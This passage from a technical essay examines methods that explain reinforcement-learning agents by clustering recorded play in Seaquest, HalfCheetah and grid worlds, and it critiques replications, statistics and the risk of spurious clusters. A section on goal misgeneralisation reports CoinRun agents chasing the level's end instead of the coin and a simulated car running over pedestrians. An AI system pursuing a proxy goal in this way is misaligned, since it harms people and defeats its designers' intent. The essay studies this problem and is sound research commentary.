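Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the Seaquest experiment with a second learning algorithm to see whether the attributions depend on how the agent learned. The original agent used discrete soft actor-critic, which rewards an agent for varying its choices as well as for scoring points. The new one used discrete batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps the agent close to actions found in the recordings. The method attributed 31% of decisions to "Submarine Bursts" with soft actor-critic and 32% with Q-learning. For "Fighting with Head Out", the shares were 26% and 24%. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the method gives consistent insights across algorithms.

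The data distances depend only on the recordings and the encoder, so they are the same in both experiments. The attributions follow those distances, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in the second experiment too, so the shares should be similar even if the two sets of agents had learned quite different things.

The rates of changed actions are also identical, to four decimal places, for all eight clusters. These rates should depend on the trained policies, so 16 explanation policies and two originals would have to produce eight exact matches. It is much more likely that a column was copied from one table to the other. The estimated values do differ between the tables, so the second experiment evidently took place, but its rates of changed actions are in effect unreported. Recalculating them from the saved policies would fix the table. One could test whether the attributions carry over by comparing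 individual decisions in the same states and checking whether the two algorithms agree more often than their shared data distances would produce.

### Matching the action instead

Rishav and colleagues avoid retraining the agent. For each cluster k, they train a model Mₖ to imitate the actions in its segments, a technique called *behaviour cloning*. They also train a policy on the whole data set. To explain a decision, they give the same situation to the policy and to every imitation model, then choose the cluster whose model comes closest to the policy. For continuous actions, closest means the smallest mean squared difference between the torques. For discrete actions, it means the smallest cross-entropy,

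−Σ p(a) ln qₖ(a),

where p(a) is the policy's probability for action a, qₖ(a) is the model's, and the sum covers all actions.

Suppose the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.7, "fire" 0.2 and "left" 0.1. An imitation model for "filling oxygen" gives the same actions 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and one for "firing" gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cross-entropies are 0.84 and 1.43, so the decision is assigned to "filling oxygen", which has the lower value.

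Learning to imitate a cluster is simpler than learning to play well and needs no rewards. The method also compares whole probability distributions, so it doesn't depend on whether one retrained agent happened to choose a different action. Because the clusters are short stretches of behaviour, the explanation can change as soon as the agent does something else.

But agreement with a model shows only that a decision resembles the behaviour the model was trained on, not why the agent made it. The invented submarine described earlier rises whenever enemies crowd the water and ignores its oxygen gauge. Imitation models trained on segments of rising and refuelling will predict "up" in many of the same situations, so its escapes can be labelled "filling oxygen", which implies the wrong reason for a correctly predicted action. The calculation doesn't test what would have happened with a full tank,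 fewer enemies or different training data.

The comparison can also favour narrow clusters. If the policy is certain to move left, the cross-entropy reduces to −ln qₖ(left), so the comparison selects the model that gives "left" the highest probability. Suppose the submarine is moving left at the surface while its tank refills. A "moving left" model that gives "left" 95% scores 0.05, and a "filling oxygen" model that gives it 60% scores 0.51. The decision is then explained as "moving left", which is accurate but only restates the action.

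The method assigns every decision to a cluster, even if none of the models fits well. Each model has learned from one kind of situation, so its predictions elsewhere may be arbitrary. A model trained on segments named "agent killed" still outputs probabilities when no enemy is near, and these might match the policy by chance. Setting a maximum cross-entropy would let the method leave a decision unexplained when no model fits well. Checking how typical the current situation is of the cluster would also help.

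Another internal check is to count how often the imitation models choose the same cluster that the encoder assigned to a step in a recorded game. The steps should come from recordings that neither the encoder nor the models saw in training, and the result should be compared with always guessing the largest cluster. High agreement would show that the models can recognise the clusters, though part of it would come from the design, because the encoder sees the current action when it assigns a step.

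Rishav and colleagues report higher fidelity and stronger human preference than trajectory-level methods, but these results do not establish a cause either. People's preference for an explanation shows only that they find it more plausible. If fidelity measures how well the chosen behaviour reproduces the agent's action, a method that selects the behaviour by that same criterion starts with an advantage. A fairer comparison would choose the cluster from the situation before the action and then test its prediction, though this would still support only the claim that the cluster predicts the action.

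### Agents with several objectives

*TREX*, published in March 2026, extends retraining to agents that pursue more than one objective. A user gives such an agent a pair of weights, for instance 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for saving energy, and the agent is supposed to find the best compromise. The framework estimates which behaviours shift that compromise towards one objective or another. It scores whole clusters by their effect on returns, so it doesn't explain single decisions.

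*TREX* also uses different data. It records a trained expert, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues remove clusters from the recordings on which the agent learned. For each pair of weights, *TREX* collects 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with a random action 5% of the time, and cuts them into 20-step segments that overlap slightly. The expert's own network embeds the segments, and k-means groups the embeddings, with the number of clusters chosen by silhouette score, which measures how much closer segments lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

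A smaller network learns from all these recordings and serves as a stand-in for the expert. Further copies learn with one cluster missing. If R is the stand-in's return on one objective and R′ is the return of a copy with a cluster missing, the relative change is

ΔR = (R − R′) / R,

so a positive number means that the removal reduced the return. The framework's main score is |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|, where w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights. (The paper prints ΔR₁ in both terms, but most of its results fit the corrected formula.) The score is high when removing a cluster helps one objective and harms the other.

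The clearest example is a HalfCheetah robot with equal weights on speed and energy saving.

| Training data | Return for speed | Return for energy saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 (up 34%) | 1,813 (down 15%) |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 (up 24%) | 2,004 (down 6%) |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 (down 29%) | 2,360 (up 11%) |

The segments closest to the centre of cluster 0 show small, slow hops, while those of the other two clusters show longer and faster strides. It makes sense, then, that a robot trained without the slow hops runs faster and uses more energy. But *TREX* reverses this result in its discussion section, where it attributes the robot's speed to cluster 0 and reports that removing the cluster saved energy and made the robot slower. The mistake is easy to make because the sign convention shows a gain in speed as −0.340, and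 it is hard to notice without checking the table because both accounts sound reasonable.

The HalfCheetah scores also leave out the user's weights, unlike those for the other two robots, so the scores can't be compared across robots. For example, Cluster 0 has a published score of 0.488, but the formula gives 0.244.

As with Seaquest, there is no control that repeats the training on unchanged data. *TREX* does give a rough idea of the noise, because the stand-in is supposed to match the expert and often doesn't. With a weight of 0.25 on speed, the expert for a swimming robot earned 51 for speed, while the stand-in trained on all the recordings earned 70. Stand-ins trained without cluster 3 and without cluster 5 earned 50 and 51, about the same as the expert. *TREX* reports these as losses of 28% and 27% caused by the missing clusters, but they could equally mean that the stand-in trained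 on all the recordings came out unusually fast.

A larger effect, in a four-legged robot, is more convincing. The robot had weights of 0.25 for travelling along one axis and 0.75 for the other, which the paper calls north. Removing a cluster of fast movement that leaned north reduced the northward return by 61%, while the stand-in and the expert differed by only about 2%. A comparison with random removals of the same size would still be useful, because any learner that imitates recordings will travel less far without recordings of fast travel. The result shows that the stand-in needed those segments, but it can't show that the expert, which learned from other data, depended on anything like them.

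With equal weights, the same robot has a cluster of fast diagonal movement that helps on both axes. Removing it reduced the two returns by 14% and 13%. Because the main score subtracts one change from the other, the cluster scores 0.004, the lowest of the three. A low score is reasonable for a measure of trade-offs, but a user who took it for general importance would dismiss the cluster most important to the robot's performance.

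Removing one cluster at a time can also miss a behaviour that appears in several of them. When HalfCheetah's weight on speed was 0.75, removing any one of its six clusters changed each return by less than 5%. The clusters might all be unimportant, or several might contain the same fast stride and be interchangeable. Retraining without each pair of clusters would help distinguish these cases, but it would require training 15 more policies. The same ambiguity affects the grid-world cells where no explanation policy changed its action, since two clusters may each have been enough to teach the agent to turn right.

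## Do the same clusters come back, and could they arise by chance?

In 2024, two groups published attempts to reproduce the method of Deshmukh and colleagues. One found few of the original named behaviours outside the grid world, while the other judged the method effective. Even a successful replication would not prove that the clusters reflect the agent's strategies, because k-means and PCA can repeatedly produce the same tidy groups and smooth curves from data that contain no strategy.

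### Two replications

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *"Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories": A Reproducibility Study*, made their own clusters and checked whether the original names fitted them. In the grid world, they required a name to fit 90% of a cluster's trajectories.

| Environment | Clusters named and illustrated in the original | Names recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid world | 3 | 3 |
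| Seaquest | 3 | 1, "Filling Oxygen" |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0 |
| Breakout | 2 | Experiment discontinued |
| Q*bert | Not studied | Experiment discontinued |

The last two rows are unfinished experiments, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked with a question mark, so they don't count against the method.

A 90% rule is much stricter than showing a few good examples, but how strict depends on the size of the clusters. The original grid world had sixty trajectories in ten clusters, an average of six per cluster, and a cluster of six meets the rule only if all six trajectories fit the name. If half of all the trajectories ended in lava, a random cluster of six would pass as "falling into lava" one time in 64, and at least one of ten such clusters would pass about 15% of the time. With ten clusters of three, that figure would be about 74%. Reporting each cluster's size and how many trajectories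 outside it also fit the name would help readers judge the rule.

The grid-world clusters may reflect trajectory length rather than the behaviours they were named for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the clusters also sorted trajectories by length when there were 60 trajectories, as in the original study, but not when there were 250.

Deshmukh and colleagues' PCA plot for the grid world adds to this suspicion. Its first axis runs from about −5 to 15 and its second only from about −0.75 to 0.75, so the embeddings lie close to a single line and the ten clusters are mostly stretches of it. The plot doesn't show what varies along the line. If it is trajectory length, short falls into lava and long journeys across the grid would land in different clusters, and the names would fit even though the encoder had separated the trajectories by little more than their number of steps. Clustering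 the trajectories on length alone and counting how many of the names still pass would be an easy test.

The other replication is *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, by Feng, Bot and colleagues. They tested the grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah, tried other clustering methods, ranked the trajectories within a cluster and enlarged the human study. They concluded that the method is effective, in its original form and in their extensions, but that people find its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

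### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The method attributes every decision to some cluster, so it can work as designed without reproducing anyone's named clusters. A run in which no "Submarine Bursts" cluster is found may still satisfy someone who asks whether the attributions are reasonable.

A program can check for "Falling into lava" by reading a trajectory's last cell, but recognising "Forward Stride" or "Running with Head Down" takes judgement, and a robot can do both at once. Some of the HalfCheetah names could be missing because nobody defined them precisely enough to recognise them again.

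Both groups also had to write their own code for the other environments, because the original code covered only the grid world. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used short training runs and moved from version 4 of the Seaquest environment to version 5. By default, version 5 replaces the agent's new action with its previous one a quarter of the time, so the same policy would produce different recordings in the two versions.

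The same names came back in the grid world, where the original code was available, but mostly didn't in Seaquest and HalfCheetah, where it was missing. The Seaquest and HalfCheetah clusters may be unstable, or the new code may differ from the old in an important way. The grid world is also the simplest environment, so its names would be more likely to come back under either explanation. Running the original code several times would distinguish between the two. Still, a method that produces "Fighting with Head Out" only with one unpublished program is of limited use to someone trying to explain a new agent.

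Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that clusters varied from run to run, and they point to a lack of proper seeding. A *seed* is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting centres for k-means. Setting it makes a run repeatable, which helps with finding mistakes, but the clusters could still change with a different seed. It is better to run the clustering with many seeds and publish how much the clusters change.

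For Seaquest and HalfCheetah, Deshmukh and colleagues used publicly available pre-trained encoders. Anyone with the same recordings could therefore start from the same embeddings, and any variation between runs would have to come from the clustering. For the grid world, they trained their own encoder, which adds another source of variation. It would be useful to know how much each source contributes, since one can fix an unstable clustering by restarting it many times and keeping the best result, while an unstable encoder needs more data or a different design.

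### What the human studies measured

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked whether people agree with the attributions. Ten participants who fully understood the grid world saw a decision, such as moving right in cell (1,1), and chose the trajectory that best explained it. In the published example, the method had attributed the decision to two of the four trajectories shown, one was random, and one came from a different cluster. Across three such studies, participants chose an attributed trajectory 70% of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 people, who chose an attributed trajectory about 72.5% of the time, again with two attributed trajectories out of four.

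Someone who guesses will choose an attributed trajectory half the time, so the results of 70% and 72.5% are 20 and 22.5 percentage points above chance. If some people always recognise an attributed trajectory and the rest guess, these results imply that 40% and 45% of people recognise it.

If the original result is 21 out of 30 independent choices, guessing would do at least as well about 2% of the time. The replication's figure would be 29 out of 40 if each person answered two questions, and guessing would do at least as well about 0.3% of the time. But the choices aren't independent, because everyone sees the same few questions. If one attributed trajectory happens to pass through the right cell, nearly everyone may choose it. If all participants agreed on every question, three questions would amount to only three observations, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so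 adding questions would help far more than adding people.

In the original study's second task, the results depended heavily on the particular trajectory. Participants marked every trajectory they thought relevant. Nine of the ten marked one of the two attributed trajectories, but participants marked the other about as often as a random one, a difference that an average over the two would hide.

Both studies measure only plausibility, since neither has an independent record of what influenced the agent. Deshmukh and colleagues take the 70% as a sign of good alignment. They attribute the remaining 30% to people failing to identify the real influences, and conclude that people need such tools. This reading assumes that participants are wrong whenever they disagree with the method, so a lower result, such as 40%, would have strengthened the argument for the method.

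The agreement may also arise because the method shows only trajectories whose context matches the decision. A test could remove this advantage by taking the wrong answers from other clusters and matching their context just as closely. If people still preferred the attributed trajectories, they would at least be responding to something about the cluster. Feng and colleagues found that people struggle more in complex environments. That would fit with people relying on visible resemblance, since a decision is easier to compare with a path on a small grid than with two seconds of Seaquest.

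### K-means divides anything

Suppose a submarine's depth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. These depths form no groups, but k-means with k = 2 will still split them at 5, and an analyst could call the halves "near the surface" and "in deep water". Using two clusters instead of one reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre from 8.3 to 2.1, so the two clusters account for 75% of the variance. Eight clusters account for 98.4%. In general, k clusters account for 1 − 1/k² of the variance of evenly spread values on a line, so a high percentage is not evidence that the groups exist.

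The names would be accurate, because the segments in one cluster really are nearer the surface, but we would have no reason to think that the agent has two modes of play with a boundary at depth 5. That boundary could be as arbitrary as a line dividing a smooth hillside into "upper" and "lower".

### A random walk looks purposeful

PCA can turn an aimless process into a smooth curve. In a *random walk*, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

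x(t) = x(t − 1) + ξ(t).

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyses a single random walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two positions is close to the number of steps between them times the average squared length of a step. PCA depends only on the distances between points, so every long walk of this kind produces nearly the same picture, whichever directions its steps took.

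The score on component k at time t is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²).

The first component therefore explains 60.8% of the variance, the second 15.2% and the third 6.8%. The walk moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, while along the second it goes out and comes back. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got curves that closely matched the formula.

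If the points were embeddings of successive moments in one long game, k-means with k = 2 on the first component would split them where cos(πt/n) is zero, exactly halfway through the recording. The obvious names for the two clusters would be something like "opening strategy" and "late strategy", even though the process had neither.

This effect has misled researchers. In *The purposeful drunkard*, Vaintrob (2025) describes plotting the output of a random sampling procedure with a colleague and seeing a curve in the top two components. Every other measurement suggested that the sampler was working correctly, so they decided it must be drifting in some hidden direction. Vaintrob later plotted random walks and recognised a similar shape. The effect depends on the number of dimensions, as his walk still looks random in 5 dimensions but appears to head in a consistent direction in 100 or 500.

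The result concerns the successive points of one walk. If 60 independent walks started from the same place in a space with enough dimensions, each would go in its own directions, and no component would explain more than about 1.4% of the variance. The result therefore doesn't apply to the 60 grid-world trajectories, because each whole trajectory is a single point. It is more likely to affect studies that embed every step of a few long recordings.

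Games also keep the agent within bounds, unlike a free random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied random walks with a pull back towards the centre. If the pull removes 1% of the distance at each step, their formula implies that a 100-step recording will look much like a free walk, while the leading components of a 10,000-step recording will have almost equal variances. A curve that fades as the recording gets longer may therefore have arisen by chance.

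A match with a random walk does not rule out meaningful change. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of an image-recognition network during training, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift, even though the network was learning. One reader of Vaintrob's post adds that when a process develops in stages, the turning point on the second component tends to fall at the middle of the development, which may not be the middle of the recording. The curve alone is not evidence of stages, but its turning point may be worth checking against another measurement.

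### One behaviour, two clusters

PCA can also produce oscillating components from data that don't oscillate. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a demonstration by Shinn (2023) that this happens when signals are smooth, or when they have the same shape but start at slightly different times. According to the summary in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each of these components has its own frequency, and the slower ones explain more of the variance.

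The effect of different starting times is easy to derive. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* does so for nerve cells that all follow one signal z(t), each with a small time shift τ. A shifted signal is approximately

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t),

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. PCA can therefore return a component shaped like z′ as well as one shaped like z, although there is only one signal.

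Fixed-length segments of play can have the same problem. Suppose every segment shows a submarine refuelling in the same way, and an analyst describes each one by its oxygen level at each of 30 steps. The cuts fall at arbitrary moments, so refuelling starts slightly earlier in some segments than in others. If z(t) is the average oxygen curve and τ is how much earlier than average a segment's refuelling starts, subtracting the average leaves approximately τz′(t). The first principal component then has the shape of z′, and a segment's score on it reflects only its time shift. K-means with k = 2 will separate early refuelling from late refuelling, and a viewer who sees some submarines with fuller tanks than others may well give the two groups different names.

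Aligning the segments on the event, such as the first step at which the gauge rises, would remove this split. One can also shift every cut by half a segment and repeat the analysis. Clusters that differ only in where the cuts fall will then exchange members.

A running robot such as HalfCheetah does repeat its movements, so real rhythms need a different check. In a random walk, component k completes k half-cycles over the recording, whatever its length. Doubling the length therefore doubles the period of a phantom oscillation but doesn't change the period of a real stride. Another check is to look for detail that smooth drift wouldn't produce. *From Neurons to Neutrons* uses this check on a network trained on nuclear physics, whose embeddings of proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. Smooth drift would keep neighbouring numbers close together.

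### Measuring whether clusters come back

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so "cluster 4" in one run may be "cluster 7" in the next. The *Rand index* compares two groupings without matching their clusters, by looking at pairs of segments. The groupings agree on a pair if both put the two segments in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters. The index is the share of pairs on which they agree.

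Clustering the six invented Seaquest segments gave {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} with oxygen measured in tenths of a tank, and {C, F} and {A, B, D, E} with oxygen measured as a percentage. Six segments make 15 pairs. The first grouping puts 6 pairs together and the second puts 7, but only A with B and D with E are together in both. Another 4 pairs are apart in both. The Rand index, the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, is therefore (2 + 4)/15 = 0.40.

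That sounds like some agreement, but random groupings with the same cluster sizes would average 0.51. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this:

ARI = (a − E) / (½(P + Q) − E), with E = PQ/N.

Here a is the number of pairs placed together in both groupings, P and Q are the numbers placed together in each, N is the total number of pairs, and E is the value of a expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average. In the example, E is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, so the adjusted index is (2 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = −0.22. The negative score means that the groupings before and after the change of units agree less than they would, on average, if the segments were shuffled at random.

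The correction for chance matters even more with many clusters, because most pairs of trajectories are then in different clusters in any grouping. Two unrelated groupings of a large dataset into ten equal clusters have an unadjusted Rand index of about 0.82.

An analyst can rerun the work, changing one thing at a time, and use the index to compare the results. Changing the starting centres tests the clustering algorithm, retraining the encoder tests the embedding, and recording the same agent again tests whether the first recordings were typical. Retraining the agent from a new seed instead tests whether agents of this kind tend to learn the same behaviours, so a low score there could reflect a real difference between the two agents.

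A stricter test uses held-out data. It splits the recordings into two halves and clusters each separately. It then assigns each segment in the second half to the nearest cluster centre from the first half, and compares these assignments with the second half's own clusters. Each game has to stay within one half, because neighbouring segments of a game are nearly copies and splitting them between the halves would inflate the agreement.

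This test catches some arbitrary clusters but not others. In a round, two-dimensional cloud with no groups, k-means with k = 2 cuts through the middle at an angle that depends on the particular sample. If every angle is equally likely, the adjusted Rand index between two samples averages about one third. But the evenly spread depths pass easily, because every large sample splits near 5. A long, thin cloud of embeddings like the one in the grid world could pass for the same reason. Clusters that don't come back are a poor basis for names, but even a repeatable split may only reflect the shape of the cloud.

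### Data with no strategy

To test whether the groups reflect more than the overall shape of the data, an analyst needs a *null model*, meaning data or an agent known to contain no strategy of the claimed kind. The same analysis has to give clearly different results on the real recordings and the null model.

The *gap statistic* uses points scattered evenly over the range of the data. For each number of clusters k, it compares J, the k-means total of squared distances to the centres, in the two sets:

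Gap(k) = average of ln J for the scattered points − ln J for the data.

The usual rule chooses the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for random error. Unlike many rules for choosing k, it can return a single cluster. For the evenly spread depths, going from one cluster to two divides J by 4 in both the data and the scattered points, so the gap stays at zero and the rule chooses one cluster. If the submarine instead spent its time near two particular depths, the same step might divide J by 100 in the data. The gap would then rise by ln 100 − ln 4, or about 3.2, and the rule would correctly reject a single cluster.

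But evenly scattered points are the wrong comparison for a process with memory. On the first principal component of a high-dimensional random walk, the scores follow a cosine, which changes slowly at both ends, so points pile up there. Splitting these points into two clusters divides J by about 5.3, compared with 4 for evenly scattered points. In a recording of thousands of steps, that difference is enough for the gap statistic to reject a single cluster, so the random walk appears to have at least two modes.

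Shuffling the data could be an alternative, but it has to change more than the order of the rows. PCA and k-means ignore that order, so shuffling the time steps after computing their embeddings leaves every cluster unchanged. A reader of Vaintrob's post suggests breaking up the correlations in the data, for example by shuffling each feature separately, and comparing the variances of the components before and after. For a random walk of 1,000 steps in a much larger number of dimensions, that would reduce the first component's share of the variance from about 61% to little more than 0.1%. This drop shows only that successive positions are related, which is true of any object that can't jump across the screen.

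A better null model keeps the smoothness and removes only the supposed strategy. Shuffling the changes between successive embeddings and adding them up again does this. It turns a random walk into another random walk, still with about 61% of its variance on the first component, so the test correctly finds nothing special. If the real recording revisits a few distinct regions much more than the rebuilt ones do, that is evidence of recurring states. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* applies the same principle to brain recordings, comparing the rotations in its data with those in ordinary shuffled data and in shuffled data that keep the original covariance.

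However, no shuffle keeps the rules of the game, so rebuilt embeddings may correspond to screens that can't occur, such as a submarine refuelling at the bottom of the sea. Play recorded from a random agent, or from an untrained copy of the network, does follow the rules, so it is also worth putting through the whole procedure. The StarCraft II study used a random agent to score its formulas, but here the random agent's own play is clustered and named. The people who name the clusters shouldn't know which agent they are watching. If they confidently name six of the random agent's ten clusters and seven of the trained agent's, the names are weak evidence about the effects of training.

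A random agent changes its action at nearly every step and usually dies early, so its clusters could differ from the trained agent's just because its movements are jerky or because it never reaches the later parts of the game. Making the random agent hold each action for as long as the trained agent typically does would deal with the first problem. Starting it from positions in the trained agent's recordings would help with the second.

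"Filling Oxygen", the one Seaquest name that Abdel Sadek and colleagues recovered clearly, is a good candidate for this test. The tank fills at the start of a game whatever the agent does, so a random agent's recordings also contain refuelling, and an encoder would probably group those segments as readily as the trained agent's. If it did, the cluster's return in the replication would be evidence about the rules of Seaquest, and we would have to look at later trips to the surface to learn anything about the agent.

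## How can a name fit what an agent does and misstate why?

A cluster's name can fit every segment in it and still give the wrong reason for the behaviour, even if the cluster appears in every run and differs clearly from a random agent's play. Agents trained on the game CoinRun are an example.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was the only source of reward, and it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The trained agents reached it reliably, so someone naming clusters of their play would probably have written "going for the coin". But when the researchers moved the coin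 to random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still getting past the enemies. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in a new environment the agent keeps its skills but seems to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

The number of coins an agent collects can be a poor guide to whether it seeks them, because a character that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have gained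 it just by avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. An agent they trained to seek the coin, using their own proprietary method, got it in 71.70% of levels, so even a coin-seeking agent beat the random program by only about 16 points.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline implies, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

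Clustering the ordinary play could not have separated "going for the coin" from "running to the right". Suppose one agent follows each rule and both take the same actions in every training level. A recording τ is then equally probable under either rule, and by Bayes' theorem

P(coin | τ) / P(right | τ) = [P(τ | coin) / P(τ | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)] = P(coin) / P(right).

The recording doesn't change the odds between the explanations, and neither would a million more like it. Embeddings, clusters and imitation models built from the same recordings can't help either. Viewers therefore choose a name based on what they already believe, and a viewer who knows that the coin is worth points will favour the coin as the explanation. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. Several rewards can fit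 the same behaviour until a new situation separates them.

The agent described as "running to the right" might have been heading for the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the true rate is very probably above 97%. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so a name based on those estimates would have differed from one based on the agent's actions.

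A little variety in training can make the obvious name much more accurate. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to seek coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner until the region that could contain the cheese in training was quite large. An analyst therefore can't assume that a little variety in the recordings has ruled out the wrong name. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether the training process predicts which goal an agent will pursue in unfamiliar environments, using over 100 training pipelines and testing each in more than 250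 such environments.

### Four ways to misstate the reason

Some labels fail because two possible causes always occur together in the recordings, as the coin and the right-hand end do in CoinRun, or the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. The two causes can also be properties of one object, such as its shape and colour. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The label "seeking the line" would have fitted everything the agent did in training, although it was mostly following the colour.

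A label can also imply that the agent chose something the environment imposed. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a simulated car that learned to drive among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Recordings of such driving would contain few near misses, and a viewer might well name a cluster "giving way to pedestrians". But the pedestrians in training had avoided the car, and when the researchers let pedestrians step into the road while looking at their phones, the car ran them over. CoinRun has a smaller version of this problem. The game ends as soon as the character touches the coin, so every successful training run stops there, which can make the coin look like the agent's goal.

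One name may cover several policies. For example, "filling oxygen" would describe both the early and late trips to the surface by Zahavy and colleagues' deep Q-network. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) deliberately created this situation with simulated cars that switch policies after a certain event. In one case, the second policy favours the topmost lane. A cluster named "driving in the top lane" could then contain moments from both policies, but only the later ones would reflect that preference.

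The last kind of failure is naming a goal when the recordings show only a movement. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it had to collect keys and was rewarded for using them to open chests. The mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense, and "collecting keys to open chests" would have sounded right. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory. The recordings supported only "collecting keys", and a viewer would have inferred the purpose "to open chests".

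### Turning an explanation into a prediction

People who interpret saliency maps face the same problem. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly have been tested. For example, one claim was that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that.

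Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has learned to represent, and what it does as a result. Researchers can then change the objects and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the claim implies. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims this way about agents they had trained, using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit.

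The first claim Atrey and colleagues tested was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks. They reasoned that, if it had, the saliency around a tunnel should follow the tunnel when the whole wall of bricks shifts sideways. Instead, the saliency weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. This is good evidence against reading the saliency map as a sign of aiming, but weaker evidence about whether the agent aims, because they measured the saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

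The second claim came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to follow a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, or counting it down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, typically because it died early, and the irregular changes were clearly harmful. The agent's success therefore depended partly on a number that a human player would ignore, and someone naming a cluster "escaping an enemy" would be unlikely to guess this.

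The saliency of the score hardly changed under any of the four alterations, so it was a poor guide to how much each alteration would affect the reward. For one type of saliency map, the correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these four correlations was statistically significant, but three were significant according to the p-values in their appendix.

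The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to watch for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are unrelated, but their appendix gives a more detailed picture for saliency maps made by blurring parts of the screen. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was distinguishable from zero. Something else that varied with distance in ordinary play probably produced most of the original pattern.

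### A test for "filling oxygen"

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether different Seaquest agents learned to respond to low oxygen. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019), the network's attention moves to the oxygen bar as it empties, and the submarine rises to refill. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) infers from similar attention maps that its agent recognises the need for oxygen. But *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) describes an agent that had not learned to surface for air. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses* found another such agent by generating screens for which the network gave particular actions a high value. Screens with little oxygen appeared for every action, not just for going up. When the agent then played the game, it died mainly of suffocation.

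For an agent that does surface, one can hold the scene fixed and change only the oxygen.

1. Save 200 moments from ordinary play, each from a different game, with the submarine well below the surface and a diver aboard.
2. Make two copies of each moment, and set the oxygen to 20% of a tank in one and 80% in the other. Leave everything else alone.
3. Let the agent play on from each copy for 60 steps, or about four seconds, and record whether it surfaces.

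Suppose the results are as follows. All of these numbers are invented.

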